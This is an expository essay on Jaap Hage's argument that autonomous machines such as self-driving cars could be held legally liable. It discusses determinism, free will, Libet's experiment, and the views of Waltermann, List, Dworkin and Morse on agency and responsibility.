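# Jaap Hage on humans, machines and legal responsibility

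## Hage's question and the terms it depends on

Jaap Hage, a legal theorist and professor emeritus of jurisprudence at Maastricht University, has argued that the law could in principle hold machines liable for what they do. If a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, for example, somebody will normally have to pay, most obviously the manufacturer, the owner or the person using the car. Could a court also hold the car itself liable? Many people would say no, because a car has no free will and does only what its programming and surroundings make it do. Hage replies that this objection, if it worked, would excuse human drivers too. Since the law still holds them liable, a lack of free will cannot be what rules out the car.

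Hage makes the argument most fully in *Theoretical foundations for the responsibility of autonomous agents* (2017). He uses "autonomous agent" to mean a computer program that interacts with the outside world without human interference. Examples include programs that trade on the stock market, "intelligent" thermostats, weapons and self-driving cars. "Autonomous" therefore does not have the moral sense that philosophers often give it, of living by principles of one's own choosing.

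Hage writes that holding programmers or users liable may work better than holding machines liable. He treats whether it does as an empirical question, and the answer can differ between systems and change over time. He does not argue that courts should start holding machines liable now, or claim that science has proved human behaviour to be determined.

### Hage's work and the texts that carry the argument

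Hage studied law and philosophy at Leiden, worked at the law school there from 1978 to 1989, and in 1987 defended a thesis on law and metaethics, *Feiten en betekenis* ("Facts and meaning"). According to his Maastricht University staff page, *Prof Dr Jaap Hage (J.C.)*, he then moved to Maastricht, first to the department of computer science and in 1991 to the law school. The bibliography dblp, under *Jaap Hage*, lists papers on AI and law from 1993 onwards. Several of the early ones develop Reason-Based Logic, a formal system for legal reasoning with rules and cases, and the books *Reasoning with Rules* (1997) and *Studies in Legal Logic* (2005) belong to the same line of work. His other subjects include the cognitive sciences and legal ontology, the study of what kind of thing a rule, a right or a debt is and in what sense it exists. His argument about machines draws on both. It asks in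 what sense a person "is" an agent, much as legal ontology asks in what sense a person "is" the owner of a house.

The earliest relevant text is a working paper of December 2016, Hage (2016), *Should Autonomous Agents Be Liable for What They Do?* It states the comparison between people and machines most plainly, and it concludes, in a "guardedly affirmative" answer, that holding machines liable is sometimes desirable, depending on the circumstances. *Theoretical foundations* followed in September 2017, in a special issue of *Artificial Intelligence and Law* on "machine law" that Hage introduced with Bartosz Brożek and Bipin Indurkhya. The article works out each step but is more reserved about desirability, which it leaves to empirical research. Hage had probably not changed his mind, because the working paper came out as a book chapter in December 2017, Hage (2017), *Should autonomous agents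 be liable for what they do?*, with the guarded yes still in its abstract.

Hage (2017), *The compatibilist fallacy*, published in the journal *Revus*, is about people and hardly discusses machines. The only machine that appears as a possible agent is the word processor that formats the author's text. Hage contrasts two views of human behaviour. The realist view starts from what, according to the sciences, exists independently of human experience. The phenomenological view starts from behaviour as people experience it, with selves who decide and act. Hage then argues against a popular attempt to keep the two views apart, but he does not say whether the practice of holding people responsible makes sense. *Theoretical foundations* takes up that question, and its answer depends on the effects of the practice.

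Two chapters in *Law and Mind*, which Hage edited with Brożek and Nicole Vincent, appeared in April 2021. In *Are the Cognitive Sciences Relevant for Law?*, Hage (2021) argues, among other things, that those sciences may upset the image of humankind on which law rests, because people are less rational than they seem and often do not know what motivates them. In the volume's introduction, *Between Law and the Cognitive Sciences*, Brożek and Hage (2021) give a small example of how a finding about people could matter to a legal rule. They point out that the sentence "Crimes may be committed only intentionally" presupposes that human beings can act intentionally, and that if they cannot, the requirement is meaningless.

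Hage wrote the other chapter, *Responsibility, Liability, and Retribution* (2021), on criminal liability, with Antonia Waltermann, a colleague at Maastricht. They are more patient with the view that *The compatibilist fallacy* attacks. They say its defenders would have to show that the realist and the phenomenological view are about the same thing and that it is desirable for both to exist side by side. Waltermann went on to write about machines separately, in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents* (2021), and thanked Hage for comments.

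Hage does not seem to have returned to the subject since. Maastricht University's list of his selected publications for 2022 to 2024 covers the objectivity of law, legal powers and competences, the relation between "is" and "ought", and law and evolution. A later article, summarised on Studia Humana's author page *Jaap Hage*, is about the logic of legal rules. His argument about machines therefore dates from 2016 and 2017, with some further work on the human side of it in 2021.

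### From four senses of "responsible" to two terms

An argument about responsible machines can go wrong from the start because "responsible" has several meanings. Hage takes his distinctions from the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who distinguished four senses of the word in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). Hart introduced them with a story about a drunken sea captain, written to show the different senses with what he called "stylistically horrible clarity", a phrase that *Hart on Responsibility* quotes.

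Role-responsibility comes with a position. The dean of a faculty, for example, is responsible for its well-being. Causal responsibility means only being the cause, as an earthquake is responsible for the fires it causes and an inattentive driver for a crash. Liability-responsibility means having to bear the consequences, usually by paying damages in private law and by undergoing punishment in criminal law. Capacity-responsibility means having the abilities without which a person cannot be liable. Someone with a serious mental disability who leaves a burning candle where it can start a fire may lack these abilities.

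Hage doubts that these are four kinds of the same thing. He thinks a role is often a ground for being responsible in some other sense, and a capacity, or the lack of one, is a ground for being liable or for escaping liability. He sets those two aside and keeps two working terms.

Hage reserves the term "responsibility" for a special case of causal responsibility, in which the cause is an agent and the result defines an act. Closing a door is such an act because the door must end up closed, and homicide is another because somebody must end up dead. In this narrow sense, the responsible agent is the one to whom people ascribe the act as its causal origin. "Liability" means having to bear the consequences. It can be legal or moral, but Hage does not count these as different kinds. They differ only in the standards that apply and the sort of consequence that follows.

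If the self-driving car brakes too late and hits the pedestrian, its responsibility depends on whether hitting the pedestrian counts as something it did, and its liability depends on whether it must bear the consequences. The car could therefore be responsible without being liable. Legal systems make the same distinction for people, as when a small child breaks a window and the parents pay for the glass, although the act was the child's. Responsibility and liability are still closely connected in practice. Hage thinks that people hold someone liable because he performed the act, but also look for an act and an agent because they want somebody to be liable.

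Hage does not always keep to this vocabulary. At the start of *Theoretical foundations* he says he will argue for holding machines "responsible" in the sense of legally liable, and in *The compatibilist fallacy* the word also covers blame and praise. The issue is ultimately liability. Hardly anyone disputes that a car can be the causal origin of an injury, and calling the collision the car's "act" would affect nobody if no liability followed.

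### Determinism, free will and the reasons for liability

Determinism is the thesis that earlier facts together with the laws of nature fix every later fact. *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives roughly this definition and distinguishes the thesis from the weaker idea that there are already truths about what people will do. Such truths do not imply that anybody must do anything, because a statement can be true without being necessary. Determinism does involve necessity. Hage illustrates this with an iron bar of a given length, heated to a given temperature for a given time under a given air pressure. The bar will then have one particular length and could not have had another.

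In *The compatibilist fallacy*, Hage says that research cannot establish that the whole world is deterministic, because determinism is a claim about what is necessary, while evidence only concerns what is actually the case. He prefers to regard determinism as a research strategy. When scientists meet events that look random, they tend to suppose that they have not yet found the law, and they keep looking. This strategy may turn out to be good in some fields and poor in others. Reading determinism this way matters later in the argument, since Hage needs a case against deserved liability that holds whether determinism is true or false.

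Hage does not formally define free will. He has in mind the everyday idea that an act is up to the person who performs it, meaning that the person could decide and that the decision was their own, not an urge that came from nowhere. Libertarians about free will (a position unrelated to political libertarianism) believe that people have this kind of control and that they would not have it if determinism were true. Compatibilism is the view that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Hage sometimes describes it as the view that people can be responsible without free will, which is a little misleading, because many compatibilists believe that people do have free will in a sense compatible with determinism. He spends the most time on a version called the capacity approach, which holds that people are responsible when they have the general capacity to be guided by reasons.

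The remaining two terms, retributivism and consequentialism, name ways of justifying liability. According to retributivism, liability is justified because the agent did wrong and deserves to bear the consequences. The term is usually applied to punishment, but Hage applies it to damages as well. Consequentialism justifies liability by its good effects, such as fewer future accidents. In an ordinary case the two can lead to the same verdict. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, a retributivist will say she has to compensate him because she could and should have stopped, and a consequentialist will say she has to because drivers who expect to pay take more care. The two are likely to reach different verdicts about the self-driving car. A retributivist has to ask whether a car can deserve anything, while a consequentialist has to ask what making the car liable would change in this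 car, other cars or the people around them.

### The argument in outline

Hage does not number his steps. Laid out in order, they come to this:

1. Acts, agents and responsibility are matters of attribution. People confer these statuses under shared social standards and do not find them in a world independent of human minds, so it is possible to confer them on machines as well as on humans.
2. Intention and free will, as people experience them, play no part in the physical chain of events that makes up human behaviour. That humans have them and machines lack them is therefore no obvious reason for treating the two differently.
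3. Humans do not deserve liability, whether or not determinism is true, and the capacity approach does not rescue the idea that they do. Machines do not deserve it either.
4. What can justify holding an agent liable is that doing so has good effects.
5. Holding an agent liable can have good effects when the agent is a human, and it can also have them when the agent is a machine of a suitable kind.

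Hage concludes that the difference between humans and machines does not in itself justify holding humans liable and never machines. In his view, whether the law should hold a particular kind of machine liable depends on the consequences of doing so.

In the working paper, Hage claims that human beings are actually like autonomous agents, not that autonomous agents are actually like human beings. This is an unusual direction for the comparison. A more familiar defence of machine responsibility would show that some machine has acquired what humans have, perhaps consciousness or a will of its own, and extend to it the treatment that humans already get. Hage instead assumes for the sake of argument that machines have no intentions and no will. That a self-driving car understands nothing and wants nothing is therefore no objection to his argument. An opponent has to show that understanding and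 wanting make the right kind of difference in the human case. For the same reason, better machines do not help the first four steps of his argument. A machine's abilities become relevant only at the fifth, where it matters whether the machine can take account of its own liability and adjust what it does.

A reader who accepts that humans are like machines could just as well conclude that courts should stop holding people liable as that they should start holding machines liable. In the working paper's abstract, Hage concedes that the analogy supports the responsibility of machines only if humans can be responsible even though they are like machines, and he promises to argue for that assumption. His appeal to attribution is meant to show that responsibility is possible for such beings, and his appeal to its good effects is meant to show that it is worth having. If either part of the argument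 fails, the comparison undermines the practice of holding humans responsible without supporting the responsibility of the car.

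## Agency as attribution, and what science leaves of the will

Hage assumes for the sake of argument that people have intentions and free will and that machines have neither, but it remains to be shown that this difference matters. A human act always has a physical side. When a driver brakes for a pedestrian, a signal runs from her brain to her leg and her foot presses the pedal, much as a signal runs from a processor to the brakes in a self-driving car. In both cases, physical events follow from earlier physical events.

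Hage thinks the driver's intention adds nothing to this chain. Scientists have had success explaining physical events through other physical events, and these explanations leave no role for intention. Nobody can say how a mental event as such would move a muscle, and Hage sees no evidence that it happens. If intention and will play no part in the chain, he doubts that having them can justify holding people, but never machines, responsible.

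Hage thinks an intention probably has a counterpart in the brain, and he accepts that this counterpart helps cause movements. He denies only that the intention "as such", meaning the driver's experience of intending to brake, causes them. *The compatibilist fallacy* describes two ways mind and brain could be related. According to the identity theory, the intention and the brain state are one thing under two descriptions. Epiphenomenalism holds that the intention is a side effect of the brain state and has no influence on it, much as an object's colour depends on the light it reflects but does not affect it.

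### Whether an intention is a cause after all

Hage's argument works well if epiphenomenalism is true. It is weaker if the identity theory is true, because an intention that is a brain state causes whatever the brain state causes. Hage could reply that the brain state moves the leg because of its physical properties, and that its being an intention is irrelevant. But the same reasoning would show that a car's software never makes it brake, since the electrical states of the chips cause the braking. Engineers who look for a fault in the program assume that the software does affect how the car brakes.

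*From Neuroscience to Law* (2020), an article about brain research and criminal responsibility, describes a third position, held by many philosophers, that the brain runs the mind somewhat as hardware runs software. On this view, every mental state needs some physical basis, but different physical states can provide it. Critics object that mental states then have no effects of their own unless they are reducible to physical states. The article leaves that dispute open but argues that the brain state underlying a decision is not an outside force acting on the person who decides. It discusses a case in which Mary bumps into John on a subway platform and he falls under a train. She is guilty of murder if she means to kill him but not if she has a seizure, even though her brain produces the movement in both cases. Her guilt depends on whether her state of mind made a difference, in the sense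 that John would not have fallen had it been different.

Intentions can pass this test, but so can the internal states of a machine. A self-driving car has states that represent the pedestrian ahead and states that set its goals, and it would not have braked if those states had been different. If an intention matters because of its causal role, the car has something with a similar role, so appealing to intentions does little to support the case against machine responsibility. Opponents need something that has effects and that the car lacks, and the natural candidate is conscious experience. This answer is possible on the identity theory, and Hage does not rule it out. The driver's experience would then be a brain state with effects, and the car might have nothing like it.

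It is also unclear why a mental state should matter only if it causes behavior. If pain were an epiphenomenon, with no effect on what people do, it would still be wrong to hurt them for fun. Similarly, an intention might matter to responsibility because of what it reveals about the agent, even if it does not cause her to move. Hage leaves room for this, because he thinks the importance of the difference depends on why people hold each other responsible.

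### Libet's experiment

The best-known evidence against the conscious will is an experiment that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues published in 1983. Participants watched a dot circle a clock face, about once every 2.5 seconds according to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, and made a small hand movement whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they said where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements. *Volition and the Brain* (Frith and Haggard, 2018) reports that this change began on average 635 milliseconds before the movement, ranging from 1,200 to 225, while the urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. *Detecting traces of consciousness in the process of intending to act* (Verbaarschot, Haselager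 and Farquhar, 2016) puts the start at about 550 milliseconds before the movement, which is 350 milliseconds before the urge. Libet argued that the conscious urge could not have started the process, because causes come before effects.

Later studies found similar times, but many researchers now doubt the interpretation. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* explains that the readiness potential is hardly visible in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues suggested that the underlying activity drifts up and down at random, and that a person moves when it crosses a threshold. On this account, the average climbs towards the threshold because every recording in it ends with a crossing, even if no decision, conscious or unconscious, started the climb. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, from April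 2025, goes further and treats the readiness potential as an artefact of averaging, because the potential shifts in the opposite direction in about a third of single trials.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tested whether the early part of the readiness potential accompanies awareness of preparing to move. Their 24 participants waited about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they liked. On roughly half the trials, a tone signalled them to stop, and they then said whether they had been preparing to move. Some earlier researchers had found a build-up before the tone when people answered yes. Gavenas and colleagues separated out the trials in which people could not stop in time, and found the build-up only in those. They conclude that the readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention. They think random drift best explains their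 results, although they mention a rival model that accounts for much of the same evidence.

Other critics ask what Libet's participants were deciding. *The performance of mind*, from January 2026, points out that they had already consciously decided to move, so only their awareness of the exact moment came late. *Free will beyond confusion*, from July 2026, notes that Libet took the readiness potential to represent only the initiation of a movement, which the person may still not carry out. The sceptical reading persists in *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, from May 2026, which accepts that Libet's experiment has problems but cites brain activity that encodes the outcome of a decision seven to ten seconds before the person is aware of it. This gap is much longer than Libet's, but brain activity can carry information about a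 decision without settling it.

Hage's argument depends very little on this. He cites Libet once in *The compatibilist fallacy*, as the last of three reasons why decisions and acts are hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world. The other two are that nobody knows how a deciding agent relates to firing neurons, and that it is unclear what an act could be apart from bodily movements. His main argument about machines does not mention the experiment. Even if Libet had found that the conscious urge came first, Hage could still have said that the urge's counterpart in the brain caused the act.

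### Acts, causes and responsibility as attributions

If intentions as people experience them do nothing, Hage has to explain why people and the law talk as though they do. He starts with how people experience their own behaviour. Somebody who runs down the stairs experiences himself as doing it and as being in control, while somebody who falls down them experiences it as something that happens to him. People extend this experience of acting to others, and from there to animals, organisations and even computer programs. This is the phenomenological view of behaviour. Hage thinks a person can feel that her will caused her act even when no will caused it, so the experience is unlike seeing a house, which is there whether or not anybody looks.

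On the realist view, acts and agents drop out of the picture. Hage does not conclude that nobody ever does anything. He distinguishes reality from what he calls the world, which contains everything that true sentences describe, including money, crimes and organisations. "She closed the door" can be true in the way that "he owes me ten euros" can be true, because people share standards for such things. (In his work on machines Hage also uses "realist" for the belief that intentions and free will are themselves mind-independent things, a belief he rejects.)

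He applies this to each element of responsibility. When somebody does something understandable and no outside force seems to be behind it, other people assume that she did it intentionally. If they also find no cause that they regard as improper, they count the act as free, and they decide which causes are improper. They can even see an act where nobody moved, as when a father deliberately does not feed his baby. Regular connections between physical events may exist independently of anybody's mind, but in Hage's view people also attribute the status of cause to one of those events. Because responsibility for an act combines agency and causation, investigators can find only facts that serve as grounds for attributing it.

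Hage infers that people could attribute agency to anything, on any grounds. Some have blamed droughts on angry gods, and legal systems hold organisations liable. People historically modelled these attributions on human agency, but he sees no difference in kind between human agents and other agents. Anyone who says a word processor is only metaphorically an agent therefore has to explain why human agency is more than a metaphor.

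If agency is a matter of attribution, as Hage argues, then machine agency is possible, but this is a fairly weak result. People could also use ice cubes as money, but they would have good reasons not to. Hage accepts that people sometimes withdraw an attribution on reflection, as when they decide that a dog is not really asking for a walk. An opponent can agree that agency is always attributed and still insist that only conscious beings with free will are suitable candidates.

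### Waltermann on "real" agents

Waltermann first uses history to answer this opponent's claim that the law cannot recognise agents that are not "real" agents. Medieval courts tried animals, and until 1957 a married woman in the Netherlands could not perform legal acts without her husband's consent. The opponent may then say that the law should recognise only real agents, even if it can recognise others. Waltermann replies that people have surprisingly little reason to believe they are real agents in the way they feel they are.

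Waltermann's evidence comes mostly from psychology. In one study, people unscrambled sentences before they had a chance to interrupt a conversation. Of those given words about rudeness, 67 per cent interrupted, against 38 per cent of a control group and 16 per cent of those given words about politeness. In a 2005 study by Uhlmann and Cohen, participants compared a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise but had little formal education, and the other was well educated but not streetwise. Participants thought the man better qualified whichever profile he had, and justified this by saying that his particular strengths were important. Waltermann also mentions judges whose parole decisions varied with the time since their last food break, and people who said they had chosen to move a finger when magnetic stimulation of the brain had moved it. She adds Libet's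 experiment and the work of the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who thought that people infer, rather than directly observe, that they have willed an act.

Some of this evidence is weak. The rudeness study belongs to social priming research, which has a poor replication record. Critics of the parole study have argued that the cases were not heard in random order, so something other than hunger may explain the pattern. Even if every study held up, the findings would mainly show that people often misjudge why they act. For example, someone may be wrong about why she preferred the male candidate, even though she did prefer him.

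Waltermann's conclusion is more cautious than the claim that there are no real agents. She says that none of the findings proves the everyday view mistaken, but that they make the intuition behind it too unreliable to decide the matter alone. She asks anyone who wants to exclude machines for a further, normative argument. That request seems fair even without the priming studies, because an intuition about what agents are does not determine whom a legislature should make liable.

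### Whether agency requires consciousness

The philosopher Kenneth Einar Himma, whom Waltermann quotes, holds that "only a conscious being can be an agent". He describes further conditions for moral agency, such as the ability to choose freely and to apply moral rules correctly in ordinary cases. If he is right, anyone who calls a self-driving car an agent misunderstands the word.

Hage can answer that Himma describes how people currently attribute agency, and that they are free to change this practice. There are also other definitions of agency, such as List's, which does not require consciousness. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List defines an intentional agent as anything that has states representing how things are, has states setting its goals, and can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. List thinks that some robots and companies qualify.

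Himma may still be right about the everyday concept. But that would not settle whether a car should be liable, and his defenders would have to explain why an agent that feels nothing should not bear the consequences of its acts. This is easier to explain for punishment than for damages, because a prison sentence is supposed to be unpleasant for the prisoner, while money compensates the victim whether or not the payer minds paying.

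### Whether companies borrow their agency

Companies, the obvious precedent for agents without consciousness, may be a poor one. A company acts only when people act for it, so one could say that its agency derives from theirs. Waltermann describes this idea of "derived" agents, in which the law may treat companies and states as agents because they consist of human beings, who are already agents. A self-driving car has no human members from whom it could derive agency.

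List denies that a company's agency is just its members' agency. Suppose that three directors of a ferry company have agreed to sail only if the ship is sound and the crew is trained. One director believes that both conditions are met, the second believes only that the ship is sound, and the third believes only that the crew is trained. If they vote on each condition separately, both pass by two to one and the ferry sails, although two of the directors think it should not. List concludes from formal results of this kind that a group can hold and act on views that cannot be inferred from its members' views on the same question. He also discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster.

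Members make up a company, but designers only cause a machine to be as it is, and List compares them to the parents of an adult. Lacking human members therefore makes a machine more independent of human agents, if anything. The objection is stronger when it concerns moral reasons, since a company may respond to them only because the people in it do. List answers that what matters is whether the company responds, not how, and that a machine might respond by other means. He did not claim that such machines existed when he wrote.

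List's view helps Hage less than it may seem to. List thinks companies and some AI systems really are agents, because the best explanations of their behaviour have to treat them as agents, while Hage thinks people confer agency in every case. List also requires more than agency for responsibility. The agent must be able to make moral judgements and respond to them, have the information it needs for this, and control its choices. A thermostat would fail these conditions even if a legislature attributed agency to it.

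### Why findings about the mind should matter to law

Many lawyers would object that brain research and experiments on the will cannot establish whom a court should hold liable, because science concerns what is the case and law concerns what ought to be. Brożek and Hage associate this attitude with Hans Kelsen, the legal theorist who wanted to keep law free of outside considerations.

*Are the Cognitive Sciences Relevant for Law?* gives three reasons why they are. First, courts have to establish facts and apply vague concepts to them, and psychologists can study how courts do this and where biases come in. Second, if law is a social phenomenon, its content may depend on what goes on in people's minds, and those who study minds could then in principle study what the law is. The third reason, which is the one that bears on machines, is that the law may rest on a wrong picture of human beings.

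Brożek and Hage accept that "is" and "ought" differ, but they argue that this gap is one of many, like the gap between a general law and a description of a single event, and need not be treated as fundamental. They see a greater obstacle in the law's use of everyday concepts such as belief, intent and guilt. People can follow the law because they understand these concepts. Rules based on a more accurate but unfamiliar picture of the mind might not work because people would find them too hard to understand.

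Carsten Heidemann, who contributed to the same volume, defends the distinction between "is" and "ought". According to Brożek and Hage's summary, he finds internal tensions in Hage's argument about the content of law and adds reasons from outside it. Hage's argument is also in tension with his earlier work. In *The compatibilist fallacy* he accuses his opponents of inferring how people ought to hold each other responsible from how they actually do, which relies on the "is"/"ought" distinction that he later says is not a hard distinction. He could reply that the mere existence of a practice is a bad reason for keeping it, but that other facts may be good reasons.

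In *The Law and Cognitive Sciences Enterprise*, Chiassoni (2021) takes a "disenchanted" look at applying the cognitive sciences to law. He asks whether they are relevant to law, whether we need them to explain what law is, whether they undermine the rule against deriving "ought" from "is", and whether they help to explain legal reasoning. He allows that they have an advantage over traditional legal scholarship in some areas but thinks that in others they add nothing substantive to the understanding of law.

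Hage's argument about machines could hold even if Heidemann were right and Chiassoni's doubts were justified, because it uses science only to check a factual claim, which involves no step from "is" to "ought". The claim is that only humans have a will that causes their acts, and some people give it as the reason why only humans should be liable. If it is false, they lose one reason for treating humans and machines differently, although they can still say that humans sometimes deserve to be liable.

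## The argument that neither humans nor machines deserve liability

A retributivist can accept the argument so far and still say that a careless driver deserves to be held liable for the harm she causes, while a car cannot deserve anything. Hage considers what he thinks may be the most important reason for this view, which is that the driver caused damage and should have refrained from her act because it would cause that damage. This reason presupposes that people can avoid wrongful acts because they see that the acts are wrong, an ability philosophers call reason-responsiveness. Hage argues that nobody has this ability in the sense that desert requires.

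### Determined or arbitrary

If determinism is true, only one future is compatible with the laws of nature and all the facts about the driver and her surroundings just before an accident, so she could not have braked in time. If determinism is false, more than one future may be compatible with them, and nothing settles which one happens. Hage calls her behaviour arbitrary in that case. *The compatibilist fallacy* gives the example of a man who suddenly wants an ice cream because some of his neurons fired without a cause. The urge happens to him, so acting on it is not a good example of free will.

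Hage sees no third possibility in which the driver herself determines what she does, because the full list of facts already includes her character, values and reasoning. He concludes that she does not deserve liability whether or not those facts determine what she does, so it does not matter to his argument that determinism is only a research strategy.

Libertarians would deny that undetermined acts must be arbitrary. A driver torn between stopping at an amber light and rushing a passenger to hospital has reasons for both, so she acts for a reason of her own either way. Hage could answer that two drivers alike in every respect might still choose differently, and that nothing about either of them would explain the difference. That seems a good answer if the question is why one of them deserves blame and the other does not.

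Compatibilists reply that even a determined act can depend on the agent, because the driver would have braked if she had cared more about pedestrians. Some add that she needs no alternative. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when asked to renounce his criticism of the Church. Dennett thinks people still regard this as a free choice. List thinks Luther could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values. He also cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists, so Hage is arguing against the majority view.

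In *The compatibilist fallacy*, Hage is suspicious of the dilemma. If a claim and its opposite both lead to the same conclusion, he writes, they may share a false assumption. For example, if a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he spent the stolen money on a necklace, both yes and no imply that he stole it. In the dilemma, the false assumption may be that free will must have a place in the realist view, among physical events. Compatibilists, as Hage describes them, drop this assumption. They leave the realist view to science and treat freedom as a status that people give to some exercises of the will.

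### Dworkin and the marriage cards

Hage thinks this kind of compatibilism is true but trivial. If people decide who is responsible for what, they can adopt any standard they like. They could hold dog breeders as a group responsible for what any dog in the country does, or hold people responsible for acts they could not help. Responsibility is then compatible with determinism only in the sense that people can attribute it without logical error. Many compatibilists would not recognise this as their view. They think certain abilities make it fair to blame somebody, whatever a society decides, and Hage still has to show that they are wrong.

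Hage argues mainly against the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who distinguished two kinds of control in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). A person has causal control only if outside forces do not determine her decisions, so determinism rules it out. She has capacity control if she is aware of making a decision, nobody else is making it through her, and she can form true beliefs and match her decisions to her settled desires, ambitions and convictions. Dworkin treated the question of which kind responsibility requires as an ethical one. He looked for the best interpretation of the existing practice and concluded that responsibility requires capacity control. Hage finds this unsurprising, because Dworkin had defined capacity control to match what the practice already requires.

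Hage imagines a community that uses playing cards to predict whether marriages will be happy. The groom draws up to five cards. Three or more red cards mean a happy marriage, and so does the ace of spades if it comes first. One day a groom draws the ace of hearts and then the ace of spades. Some people want him to keep drawing, while others think the two aces already settle the matter. Both sides can appeal to the purpose of the rules, but an outsider would tell them to stop predicting marriages with cards. Hage thinks people should be equally willing to question the whole practice of holding each other responsible.

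Hage uses the term "compatibilist fallacy" for justifying this practice by appealing to the practice itself. In his work on machines, he describes a "hermeneutic fallacy", the mistake of thinking that understanding why a practice works as it does justifies it. He regards both as cases of inferring how things ought to be done from how people do them. In tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, a judge can, for example, justify ordering a driver to pay by showing that the driver meets the legal conditions for liability, but this does not show that tort law should exist.

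Hage is right about that difference, but he is a little unfair to Dworkin. For Dworkin, interpreting a practice meant finding the principles that show it in its best light, which takes moral judgement as well as description. Card reading is also easier to discredit, since anyone can count how many of the predicted marriages turn out happy. If determinism were true, the practice of holding people responsible would fail a similar test only if it assumes causal control, and Dworkin was trying to find out, among other things, whether it does.

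### What a driver could have done

The capacity approach might still be right even if Dworkin's argument for it fails. Hage takes his main statement of it from the American legal scholar Stephen Morse, whom he quotes at length in *The compatibilist fallacy*. Morse reasons that law consists of rules meant to guide behaviour, and that such rules would be pointless if people could not understand them and act on them. On his view, people are responsible if they have a general capacity for rationality, even if they fail to use it on a particular occasion. Young children and people with dementia lack it, which explains why the law excuses them.

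Hage asks what it means to have a capacity that one did not use. He answers with possible worlds, the complete ways things could have been. A world counts as possible only relative to a set of constraints, which can include laws of logic, laws of physics and particular facts. If *C* is such a set, his definition comes to this:

> An agent can do *X* relative to *C* if and only if the agent does *X* in at least one world that satisfies every constraint in *C*.

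In Hage's view, "possible" has no clear meaning without a set of constraints in mind. Adding a constraint can rule out possible worlds but never adds any. John could have red hair if the only constraints are the laws of logic and physics, but not if they also include the fact that he has just dyed it brown.

If *C* contains only the laws of nature, everybody has the same capacities, so even people who never learned to drive have the capacity to drive. If it contains all the laws and all the earlier facts, determinism leaves only one possible world, and people can do only what they actually do. Without determinism, other possible worlds may remain, but which of them becomes actual is arbitrary. A useful notion of capacity therefore has to include some facts and leave others out.

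Hage illustrates this with a driver called Claude (a person in a 2017 article, not the AI model), who has an accident because his children's quarrel in the back seat distracts him. Lawyers would treat Claude's general ability to drive as a constraint, but not the distraction. He avoids the accident in some of the possible worlds that meet their constraints, so they say that he could have avoided it and hold him liable. Under determinism, if the distraction and every other fact were also constraints, there would be no possible world left in which he avoids the accident.

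The test works just as well for a machine, although Hage does not apply it to one in this way. Suppose low sun dazzles a self-driving car's camera and the car hits a pedestrian. If the constraints include the car's hardware and software and the dry road, but not the sun, the car brakes in some of the remaining worlds, so it could have braked. If they also include the angle of the sun and the exact state of the camera, it could not have braked. An engineer would include the sun when testing the camera but not when testing the brakes.

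Hage considers the choice of which facts to leave out normative. He compares two women who leave their exams unsigned, one because a kidnapper has taken her baby and the other, an addict, because she will get drugs only if she does not sign. Anyone who says that only the addict could have signed may be judging what ought to motivate people. If so, "she could have signed" cannot be a reason for holding the addict responsible, because it is already part of the same judgement.

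### Finding a rule for what to leave out

Hage is right that capacities are relative to constraints, but that does not make every choice of constraints a moral decision. A doctor who says that a sleeping patient can walk is ignoring the fact that the patient is asleep, not making a moral judgment. Morse's general capacity is similar. Before anyone decides who should be liable, psychologists can test whether someone understands rules and usually acts on them. The results will differ between a healthy adult and someone with advanced dementia whether or not determinism is true.

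It is harder to explain why a general capacity should make someone deserve liability for a particular failure. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (List 2011, published in a journal in 2014) describes a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly but freezes at an audition. She has the general ability, but she can do little to play better at that moment. Claude may likewise be a good driver who could not have paid attention just then.

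Michael Moore (2016), a legal philosopher and a compatibilist, agrees with Hage that Morse has left something out. In *Stephen Morse on the Fundamental Psycho-Legal Error*, he discusses Morse's claim that it is a mistake to excuse people merely because factors outside their control caused their choices. Morse defends this claim from inside the law, for instance by pointing out that no legal excuse depends on whether the defendant's will was free. Moore considers this defence incomplete without a compatibilist moral philosophy that can answer critics from outside the law, and he thinks such a philosophy is available. In his version, roughly, a person could have chosen otherwise if she would have done so had she wanted to badly enough.

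This gives a rule for leaving facts out, because it ignores how strong the person's wants actually were. But *Free Will and Modal Responsibility* (Knowles, 2025) describes a familiar problem for "if she had wanted to" accounts. Someone hypnotized not to want a walk would still go for one if he wanted to, yet he is not free to go.

List instead holds fixed the facts that the best theory of human behaviour uses and leaves out the physical detail beneath them. Under determinism, a complete description of every particle in the driver and her surroundings allows only one future. But many arrangements of particles fit a description of what she sees, believes and wants. Some may lead to her braking and others to her driving on, so both acts are possible relative to this coarser description. List's rule does not depend on whom anyone wants to blame, so it answers Hage's complaint that there are no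 obvious criteria.

It is not the lawyers' rule, however. Claude's distraction is a psychological fact, so List would have to include it and ask whether a driver in exactly that state of mind might still have braked. If not, Claude had no alternative. If so, Hage can say that Claude's beliefs and desires did not determine what he did, so his action again looks arbitrary. List could reply that reasons can explain a choice without making it inevitable, but he would then be defending desert much as a libertarian would, and not only by choosing the right level of description.

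Other critics doubt that the levels are independent enough for List's purposes. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses assumptions List accepts to build a simple probabilistic model in which physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses an "atomic slit case" to argue that physical information is relevant to what is possible for agents.

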